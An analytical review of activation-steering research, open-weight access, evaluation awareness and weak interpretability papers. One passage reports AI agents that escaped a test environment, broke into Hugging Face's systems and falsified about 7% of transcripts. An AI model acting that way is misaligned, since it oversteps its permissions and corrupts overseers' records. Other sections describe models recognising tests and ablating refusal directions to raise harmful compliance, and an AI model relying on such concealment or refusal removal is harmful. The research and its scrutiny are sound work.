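AV stands for "activation verbalizer" and AR for "activation reconstructor". A description that omits important information should give a poor reconstruction. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

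These monitors read activations without changing them, and reading activations was also what simple methods did best in AxBench. Anthropic did announce one use of steering in a product. The system card for Claude Fable 5 named steering vectors among several hidden safeguards that would make the model less useful for developing frontier AI, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours. The objection is understandable, because a customer would have had no reliable way to tell a steered answer from an ordinary bad one.

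### Which way the ideas flowed

Research on open-weight models arguably supplied methods that companies later adopted. Turner and colleagues published vectors made from single prompt pairs two years before Anthropic used such vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arditi worked on the refusal direction and then on persona vectors, which Anthropic later used on Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind cites the refusal direction as an example of a testable claim about a model's internals.

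On the other hand, companies had access to activations all along. Subtracting one average from another is a simple idea, and someone at a company would very likely have tried it even without Llama 2. Anthropic employees also helped develop CAA, and Turner's main experiments didn't need an open-weight *chat* model.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Companies might have discovered steering without open-weight models, but these models let many more people find out which simple versions worked and where they failed. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much unpublished work they had already done, so it is hard to estimate how much open-weight models contributed.

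Ideas have also moved in both directions between AI companies and outside researchers. Anthropic introduced the J-lens, a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, and a post on the forum LessWrong presented an improved version called the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built that improvement into a newer version and released the code, demonstrating it on Qwen3.6-27B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released trained versions of their tool for open models.

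Anthropic's fellows still develop methods on open-weight models, which lets outsiders repeat the work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that individual neurons in these models can steer behaviour about as well as trained methods.

So far, only the general technique has reached frontier models, and it's unclear how well particular results carry over. Ali and colleagues found that steering refusal had a weaker effect on the 13B version of Llama 2 than on the 7B version, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes and measured different behaviours. The Claude experiments on destructive actions and evaluation awareness also don't test whether a single direction controls refusal, a question Arditi and colleagues left open for closed models.

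### What outsiders still can't check

Anthropic published the wording of its prompt pairs, so anyone can try the same method on an open-weight model. Outside researchers can't repeat it on Claude, so they have to trust the company's choice of steering strengths, which Anthropic says it tuned ad hoc, and the classifier it used to exclude garbled replies.

Later system cards don't always report the most important quantity, which is how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Steering had provided a rough estimate of this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts scored as evaluation-aware, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A transcript counted only if the model's internal signals connected its recognition of the test to a concrete choice. But the Mythos 5.2 card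 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

The percentages also depend heavily on how a company counts. After removing transcripts whose set-up mentioned testing, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns, with another 9.4% unclear. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of whole transcripts, scored by a different method, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

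Outside investigators can lack access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI, as Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. They had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved or examine its activations. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

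Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. To check a steering result properly, the evaluators would need to run their own interventions on the model, including steering with random vectors of the same strength, and be free to publish their findings.

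## Cheap steering experiments and the growth of weak papers

An outsider needs Anthropic's permission to test a steering vector on Claude, but a student can run much the same experiment on a small open-weight chat model in an afternoon without asking anyone. This has made steering a common first project in interpretability and an easy way to produce results that don't hold up.

### What a first steering study costs

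Suppose a student wants to make a 7-billion-parameter chat model more cheerful. The student needs a few hundred prompts, half asking for cheerful replies and half for neutral ones, and a language model can write these in minutes. The chat model fits on one gaming card. Processing a prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 256 prompts of 100 tokens need

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 256 \times 100 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

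A card that sustains $10^{13}$ operations per second would finish in 36 seconds, and the student would have a difference-in-means vector.

Generating replies takes longer. Testing 32 layers at five strengths on 50 prompts produces 8,000 replies. At 200 tokens each, that is 1.6 million tokens, which take about 27 minutes to generate at 1,000 tokens per second. The student may not need to write much code either, because Panickssery and colleagues published theirs.

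The result is also easy to show. In Turner and colleagues' example, steering makes the model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, and a reader needs no training to see the change. Few other experiments on a language model's internals give a beginner such a striking result on the first day.

### How a weak steering paper goes wrong

A weak steering paper typically tests one behaviour in one model, picks the best layer after seeing the results, shows a few hand-picked replies and compares the steered model only with the unsteered one. Each of these choices can make a poor steering vector look good.

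A paper that reports results on only one model may leave out others where the method failed. If a method works in half of all chat models, a student who tries three has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one where it works.

Cheerful replies probably contain more exclamation marks than neutral ones, so a steering vector for cheerfulness may also add exclamation marks. If a language model rates the steered replies, the exclamation marks may raise their cheerfulness scores. Rating the same replies for anger as well could expose the mistake, because exclamation marks might raise that score too.

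**The best layer, chosen afterwards.** Suppose the vector does nothing, and every reply has a 50% chance of counting as cheerful. With 50 replies per layer, chance alone gives each layer's score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 32 independent scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high, so the best layer should score around 65%. If the student also tries five strengths at each layer, the best of the 160 scores should be around 69%. The paper would then report a rise of 19 points from a vector with no effect. Neighbouring layers often produce similar replies, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another removes the inflation.

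If a vector produces a striking reply only 5% of the time, 100 attempts have about an 88% chance of yielding at least three. A paper that prints only three of those replies looks the same as one about a vector that works almost every time.

Without a prompt and random vectors as baselines, a student can't tell whether steering works better than asking the model to be cheerful, or whether any disturbance of the model would have worked as well.

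The time these baselines take is a poor reason to leave them out. At the speed above, testing 20 random vectors on 50 prompts each would add a little over three minutes, and a prompt baseline would add ten seconds. It seems more likely that beginners don't know they need the baselines, or that a positive result is more tempting to write up without them.

Cheap experiments can also make the problem worse because people test hunches they would otherwise have dropped. If 10 of 100 steering ideas are right, careful studies might confirm 8 of those and wrongly confirm 5% of the other 90, so about 36% of the positive results would be false. If loose methods raise the error rate from 5% to 30%, the false share rises to 77%. If cheap experiments also attract worse ideas, so that only 5 in 100 are right, it reaches 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the literature could get worse even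 if no researcher became more careless.

### Growth at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Nobody seems to have counted steering papers or measured how many have these faults. The best evidence of growth comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has met three times alongside large machine-learning conferences. After the 2026 edition, its programme chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, analysed the submissions.

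The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last increase took only seven months. Between 2024 and 2026, single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions (about 13) to 24% (about 190), which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. In 2024, 6% of submissions came from someone who was first author on more than one paper. By 2026, the share was 19%, and one person was first author on six.

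The chairs also ran every paper through Pangram, a detector that looks for the style of AI-written text. NeurIPS had used the same detector and thresholds on its 2026 position papers, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review for breaking its rules on AI use. At the workshop, over 90% of spotlight papers, which the organisers had picked as the best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Rejected papers had the most flagged text. Papers by solo authors and by people with several first-author submissions also had more than average.

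This analysis measures writing style across all of mechanistic interpretability, so it doesn't show how many steering papers are weak. A careful study could get a high score because its author used AI to improve their English, while a worthless experiment written up by hand would get a low one. Reviewers may also have marked papers down because they disliked the style.

The chairs rejected 59 papers, about 7%, before review. Automated checks flagged abstracts that looked AI-written and references that looked invented, and one of the chairs then read each flagged paper. They rejected only papers with incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously false citations. A clearly written steering paper with no baselines would have passed this screening, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how many submissions had weak methods.

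Peer review may also be getting worse at catching such papers. In 2026, the detector flagged half the reviews as at least partly AI-written and 17% as entirely AI-written. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review that looked human-written and one that looked AI-written. On average, the reviews that looked AI-written gave these papers scores 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, but it suggests reviewers who delegate to AI are more lenient towards the papers that most need checking.

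### Open weights, coding agents and newcomers

The chairs didn't try to separate the causes of this growth. Open weights clearly contributed, since nobody can steer a model without access to its activations. But the timing suggests they weren't the main cause of the latest jump. Llama 2 had been available for about a year when the workshop first met, and submissions more than doubled in seven months of 2025 and 2026 without any comparable change in access.

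AI coding agents fit the timing better. An agent can now write the code for a steering experiment, run it and draft the paper. Steering studies suit agents well because they are short and produce a numerical result. Submissions have also surged in fields unrelated to open-weight models. arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and about twice as many, 20,569, in September 2024. The monthly total nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools.

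The number of researchers was also growing. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, notes that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author it considered qualified to review.

Computational linguistics is under the same strain. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions to its shared reviewing service for the field's conferences, up 62% from January. The service had 23% more reviewers but only nine more qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. Conference deadlines may explain some of the jump in submissions. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record.

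We can't tell from these figures how many newcomers would have written a paper without an agent. The causes probably reinforce one another, since open weights make steering experiments possible and agents let more people run them and write them up. Interpretability already has a reputation for weak papers. ICLR's organisers point to a post by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, that discusses "slopterpretability".

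### What a cheap replication can correct

Steering takes little computing power, which also makes published claims easier to check. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an independent researcher repeated the refusal-direction test on seven chat models, all with fewer than about 10 billion parameters because the researcher had limited computing power. For each model, the researcher ablated one direction at a time and had a language model score how much the replies complied with harmful requests. The table gives the score for the most effective direction.

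| Model | Compliance after ablation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3 Mini | about 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |

The original result held up in Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, which were among Arditi and colleagues' thirteen models, but most refusals remained in the two Llama 3.2 models. Small size alone can't explain this, since the highest score came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two students, one testing only Qwen and the other only Llama 3.2, would have reached opposite conclusions about whether one direction is enough.

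The replication has some weaknesses common in studies done with few resources. The first test used only about 100 prompts, the AI judge could award only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the best layer was chosen afterwards. But these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap between 90% and 21%. Picking the best layer tends to inflate a score, so the low Llama scores are, if anything, too high.

The researcher then re-tested the Llama 3.2 models on 500 prompts, removing several directions at once. In the 1B model, compliance rose from 25% with one direction removed to 37% with three, then fell to 30% with five. In the 3B model, it rose from 26% to 34% and then 37%. The researcher concludes that refusal in these models is spread over several directions. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because most refusals remained even with five directions removed. The method may have missed the direction that mattered,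 as Wang and colleagues' five general directions probably did.

The researcher also checked whether unrelated topics in the harmful and harmless prompts had distorted the refusal direction, by making 1,000 new pairs that differed mainly in intent. On Qwen 1.8B, the new pairs gave only slightly better results, so the distortion seems minor in that model.

Large companies have little reason to publish checks like this, but someone with one graphics card can do them, which is a fairly good argument for keeping entry costs low. ICLR's data also support this. ICLR describes many of the papers it accepted with no qualified reviewer among their authors as excellent, although it rejected a quarter of such papers before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee.

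The argument against easy steering experiments is that the papers they produce take up other people's time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. Replication doesn't fully solve this problem, because few people will bother to re-run the experiments in an obscure steering paper, and readers may never find the correction among hundreds of other submissions.

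### Limits on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. The cap may also do little to reduce total submissions if most submitters send only one or two papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the rise might have been larger without it.

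Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission limit ties the amount of science it records to the time its volunteers have. With AI tools, a researcher can sometimes go from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. In steering research, those most affected could include careful researchers who want to post short replications one at a time.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose single-author submissions had risen 13-fold in a year, chose a limit that depends on the number of authors. TMLR announced its quotas in June 2026. Each author has a yearly budget, and every paper uses part of it. Nihar Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, derives the basic rule from a model of how readers assign credit. In this model, the first author of a paper with $a$ authors gets a share $1/H_a$ of the credit, where

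$$H_a = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{a}$$

If the paper also costs each author $1/H_a$, adding names lowers each author's cost and credit by the same proportion, so a first author gains nothing by adding people who did no work.

TMLR adopted a more generous version. An author can submit two solo papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each, and active reviewers and editors get twice that allowance. Under the credit model, two solo papers earn 2 units, while nine papers with nine authors each earn the first author $9/H_9 \approx 3.2$ units, so an author would gain credit by adding eight names to every paper. Shah acknowledges that generous versions no longer prevent this. But each added person would use up some of their own allowance, which should discourage the practice somewhat.

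Conferences have set limits that address the shortage of reviewers more directly. For 2027, ICLR allows an author at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and at most 20 papers in total. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, so the first limit will affect far more people. ICLR also publishes rejected papers with their authors' names, a practice the workshop's chairs recommend for other venues. Since October 2026, authors submitting to ACL Rolling Review have had to supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, or enter the paper in a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity.

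None of these quotas would stop a person from submitting one steering paper with no baselines. Some of TMLR's other measures address this problem more directly. An editor invited authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. From January 2027, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), some authors will have to pass an automated interview before full review. TMLR is also trying out an AI-written review of each paper's soundness alongside the human reviews. The AI review could be used to check for missing random vectors, although the workshop's experience with AI-written reviews is a reason for caution.

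TMLR will also expect much more ambitious projects than it did a year or two ago. That should make a one-model steering demonstration harder to publish, but it might also lead to the rejection of a modest replication on seven small models.

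## Whether open weights moved safety research from prompts to internals

Research on activation steering depends on being able to read and change a model's activations. Open-weight chat models gave outside researchers this access, which let them run experiments they couldn't have run on ChatGPT or Claude. It is much less clear that open weights also caused a larger share of safety research to study internals instead of prompts, partly because nobody seems to have measured that share.

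### What each line of work needed

Most of the experiments on steering and refusal needed activations. Some also needed gradients, which show how a small change to each number inside a model would change its output, and a few required changing the weights. The last column shows whether an outsider could have done the work through a closed model's ordinary interface.

| Line of work | Access to the model | Several model families? | Ready-made tools or data | Could a closed model have served? |
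|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tests of refusal | Text only | Useful | Sets of harmful requests | Yes, to show that a safeguard can fail |
| Early steering, including CAA | Activations | No | Multiple-choice questions, mostly from Anthropic | No |
| Re-tests of steering | Activations | Yes | Published methods and datasets | No |
| The refusal direction | Activations | Yes, five | Sets of harmful requests, a safety classifier | No |
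| One refusal direction or many | Activations, plus gradients for the cones | Yes | Sets of harmful requests | No |
| Reasoning models and agents | Activations | Yes | Dummy tools for the agents | Partly, to count refusals with and without tools |
| Sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 | Activations | No | Gemma Scope | Only for the prompt baseline |
| Defences added by retraining | Activations, gradients, changed weights | Useful | Public jailbreak tests | No |
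| Defences applied at run time | Activations | Useful | Sets of harmful requests | No |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude | Activations | No | Anthropic's own sparse autoencoders | Yes, but only for Anthropic |

The last row shows that these limits come from the access developers give outsiders. Anthropic steered a closed model, and a developer could in principle let customers do the same.

The strongest argument that open weights mattered may be that even company researchers need them to compare model families from different companies. Someone at Anthropic can steer Claude but not Gemini or GPT. No single company could have tested the refusal direction in models from Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta unless those companies had shared their weights.

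### What researchers do with open and closed models

The largest relevant study is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It covers papers that named one of eight open model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, in the title or abstract, with up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. Of 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that needed its weights. The 258 include 16 duplicates, because some papers used more than one family.

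About 67% of the 258 papers involved fine-tuning a model, and 27%, or about 70, involved examining its internals. The second group includes papers that visualised attention or tracked how weights change during training, so probably far fewer involved anything like steering. In one of the examples closest to steering, researchers in Singapore looked for the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for safety, then edited those layers to help the models resist jailbreaks.

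Miller and colleagues also read 137 papers that used closed models. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 prompted the models, and none fine-tuned them. The team found the other eight only by searching for them specifically. Those papers fine-tuned GPT-3 models through OpenAI's service, which let customers upload a limited amount of data, adjust a few settings and see summary scores during training. Customers couldn't have used it for a method like circuit breakers, which needs a loss computed from activations.

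This is good evidence about what access permits, but it can't show a shift from prompts to internals. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, because that work could have been done with a closed one. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers that examine the internals of open models and 20 that only prompt them, then 60 and 140 two years later. The number of papers examining internals has tripled, but their share has fallen from 50% to 30%. A reader who saw only the papers on internals would see the rise from 20 to 60 but not the fall in share.

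*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of published findings about AI models, gives some idea of what researchers do when they aren't limited to prompting. It contains 1,026 findings that a language model extracted from papers accepted at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, and it labels the evidence for each. Evidence counts as interventional if researchers changed something inside the model and recorded the effect, as in steering, and as correlational if they measured and compared some quantity without changing anything inside.

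Most findings rested on correlational evidence, which was common for both open and closed models. The interventional findings came mostly from open models. Access to weights therefore seems necessary for interventional research, but many researchers who have it don't do that kind of work. The catalogue covers only the roughly 15% of papers that an automatic score ranked as most relevant, so it isn't a representative sample. Two years of papers from one conference also can't show a long-term trend.

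### How capable the studied models were

If open chat models had transformed research on internals, researchers should have moved to them fairly quickly. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) checked this using 184 papers from a review of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. For each paper, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model it studied. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and guessing scores about 25%.

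Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. Meta reported about 45% for the smallest Llama 2, so most of these papers studied only models weaker than any Llama 2 model. Some came out before Llama 2 did, and others must have been nearly finished by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also estimated missing scores from similar models. Even so, the figure weakens the case that Llama 2 was the main reason people studied internals.

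Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from the cost and difficulty of running large models. That is plausible, but a researcher tracing how a model completes a simple sentence may prefer a small model because it has fewer parts to trace. The 40% line has also become a poor marker of capability, because a model that runs on a cheap graphics card can now pass it easily. Shah and colleagues measured 61% for Qwen3-1.7B in 2026.

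The NNsight software and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service, let research groups share large models instead of each running its own. A researcher uses NNsight to write an experiment that reads or changes a model's activations. NNsight records the steps as a graph without running them and sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded across many graphics cards. NDIF runs the model, makes the changes at the requested layers and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

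Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, or 11 GPUs with 80 GB each. Ten groups running separate copies would need 110 GPUs, while NDIF can run several users' experiments on one copy. Doing the calculations on the server also avoids large downloads. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 4 GB of activations in this model, but an average activation at one layer takes up only about 33 KB.

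NDIF hosts open-weight models, but a company could use the same design to let outsiders experiment on a closed model without giving them the weights. Miller and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do this, because detailed access could expose trade secrets. If companies did offer it, much of the research in the table would no longer depend on open weights. Any shift toward studying internals therefore comes from access to them, which outsiders have mainly got by downloading weights.

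### Other explanations for the growth of internal research

Researchers were studying GPT-2's internals years before Llama 2. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on each model and found that 49 of the GPT-2 papers and 58 of the Llama 2 papers needed the weights, although most of those that did may have involved fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues ran their main steering experiments on GPT-2-XL.

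Researchers were studying the internals of GPT-2, itself an open-weight model, before Llama 2 was released in July 2023. Open weights may still have led to internal research, even though it began before Llama 2. Because GPT-2 had no refusals to study, Llama 2 and later models probably changed what people studied inside models more than whether they looked inside at all.

Better software also made research on model internals easier over the same years. The transformers package gave researchers a common way to run many different models, and TransformerLens, from 2022, gave them built-in access to activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show an edit to three neurons that takes six lines of ordinary code but three in NNsight. None of this software is much use without weights, so it complements open weights as an explanation more than it competes with them. Still, it is hard to say how much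 of the growth in this research either would have produced alone.

CAA and the refusal-direction paper both began in programmes that train new AI safety researchers. Without Llama 2, the same people might have studied something else inside GPT-2, and it might have taken longer for someone to look for Llama 2's refusal direction if the programmes hadn't existed. I don't know of any data that could separate the effect of the programmes from the effect of Llama 2's release.

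AI companies' research on model internals may have made the topic more attractive to newcomers, regardless of which models were available. However, outside researchers still needed models whose internals they could experiment on.

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose more than fivefold in two years, but those counts don't measure how research on prompting changed. Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys in which research on closed models was common and often growing. Because the whole field was growing, research on internals could have grown enormously while its share of safety research stayed the same or fell.

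Wider use of open-weight models also doesn't settle whether safety research moved to internals. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used automated classifiers to identify 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 that had used language models in research. Among papers that used only one model family, GPT's share fell from 80.9% to 44.2%, and by 2026, 44.0% used an open-weight family. But the study doesn't record whether researchers looked inside the models, and a researcher may choose an open-weight model because it is cheap or good at Chinese.

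Dunivin argues that openness isn't the main attraction of Chinese open-weight models. After adjusting for date and field, papers with authors at Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no observed link to China. The figures for other open-weight models were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin reasons that if these authors preferred openness, they should also have used more Llama and Mistral. This is suggestive but not decisive, because someone who wants open weights needs only one good model family and may have found it in Qwen. Dunivin acknowledges that the data can't identify researchers' motives.

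### From Llama to Qwen

Research that needs downloadable weights depends on the few companies that publish good ones. For a while that mostly meant Meta, but by early 2026 researchers and developers had largely moved to Alibaba's Qwen. The first two rows below come from Dunivin and the others from Lambert and Brand.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using one model family, first half of 2026 | 8.6% | 22.0% |
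| Papers using several model families, first half of 2026 | 41.3% | 62.1% |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 476 million | 942 million |
| Share of new fine-tuned and adapted models, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |

Llama appeared in 58.7% of the 2024 papers that used several model families. Its share of new adapted models peaked at 44% in August 2024, when Qwen was beginning to catch up.

Switching model families can change the apparent answer to a research question. In the independent replication on seven chat models, ablating one direction removed most refusals in Qwen 3 1.7B but few in Llama 3.2 3B. Suppose, for simplicity, that ablation's success rate stays at 90% in one family and 20% in another. If the first family's share of published experiments rises from 30% to 70%, the average success rate rises from 41% to 69%. A reader might conclude that refusal had become easier to control, even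 though neither family had changed.

Developers' choices also affect which questions are easy to study. AxBench used Gemma 2 partly because Google had already trained sparse autoencoders for it. A model's refusals reflect its developer's policies, so refusal research that concentrates on Qwen will mostly describe what Alibaba trained its models to decline.

Meta turned to closed models after Llama performed worse than the company had hoped, according to a Korean news report, *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준* (설, 2026). In August 2026 it released open weights again, for the 30-billion-parameter model Muse Glimmer, under a licence that *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes as permissive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day against concentrating control of advanced AI in a few institutions.

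This didn't commit Meta to opening everything. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of a stronger model it had introduced earlier that week, according to 界面新闻's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026). Meta's current policy therefore seems to be to open some capable models and keep its best one closed.

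Neither new release is an easy replacement for Llama 3 8B. Muse Glimmer needs 60 GB at 16 bits, too much for a gaming card unless the user compresses the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the larger model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. That leaves at most about 10 bits for each of its 816 billion parameters, so the weights have to be quantised. Researchers who want a small recent model can still use Gemma 4.

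Meta can't take back the copies of Llama 2 that researchers already have. OpenAI, by contrast, changed its fine-tuning service twice while Miller and colleagues worked on their study, and one change halved the amount of data a customer could upload. With open weights, though, researchers who can't run newer releases may keep studying old models, and their results may gradually become less relevant to the models people use.

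### What weights can't answer without the training data

A model's weights show the result of training but very little about how it happened, and none of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its pretraining data. Better steering experiments therefore can't answer several questions about refusal.

One question is whether newer base models refuse harmful requests because they learned from ChatGPT's refusals on the web. With access to the training data, a researcher could search for copied refusals, train one small model with them and another without, and compare how often each refuses.

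Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, to find out when a refusal direction appears. Meta published Llama 2 from only two points, before and after chat training. Those two versions could look the same whether the direction appeared suddenly in the first hour of chat training or built up slowly during pretraining.

Researchers also benefit from having several models trained on the same data with different random starting points. If refusal takes up one direction in some runs and several in others, chance differences in training may explain part of the dispute over how many dimensions it has. The study of jailbreaks in models from 75 training runs is unusual because it can examine this kind of variation.

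Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models released with training data, training code and checkpoints. Pinto included an OLMo chat model in the experiments on steering agents, so at least one of these families can already be used to study refusal. But these models are less popular than Llama and Qwen, and a finding about how OLMo learned to refuse might not apply to a model trained on different data.

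### Evidence that would settle the causal question

The most useful missing data would be a yearly count of safety papers from about 2019, sorted by whether the researchers only prompted a model, fine-tuned it, read its activations or changed them. It would have to include papers that only prompted open models. *Modelpedia* already records the model and type of evidence for each finding, so someone could extend it to earlier years and sample papers randomly instead of by relevance.

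A rising share of internal research still wouldn't show that open chat models caused it. A better test would compare refusal, which researchers need a safety-trained model to study, with topics they could already study in GPT-2, such as how a model recalls facts. If $s$ is the share of papers on a topic that examine internals, then a rough estimate of the effect is

$$(s_{\text{refusal, after}} - s_{\text{refusal, before}}) - (s_{\text{recall, after}} - s_{\text{recall, before}})$$

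Suppose the share rose from 5% to 35% for refusal after July 2023 and from 30% to 40% for factual recall. The estimate would be 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Better software and more students should have helped both topics, and the subtraction removes their effect if they helped both equally. If the estimate were near zero, it would be hard to argue that open chat models caused a shift, even though they made particular experiments possible.

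ChatGPT came out only eight months before Llama 2, so there may be too few earlier papers on refusal in chat models to give this comparison a reliable baseline. Training programmes may also have directed newcomers towards refusal in particular, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that effect.

A randomised experiment could avoid both problems. If a service like NDIF, or a company offering access to a closed model, had more applicants than places, it could choose by lottery and later compare what the accepted and rejected applicants published. That would measure how access changes research now, though the effect might have been different in 2023, when far fewer people knew how to steer a model.
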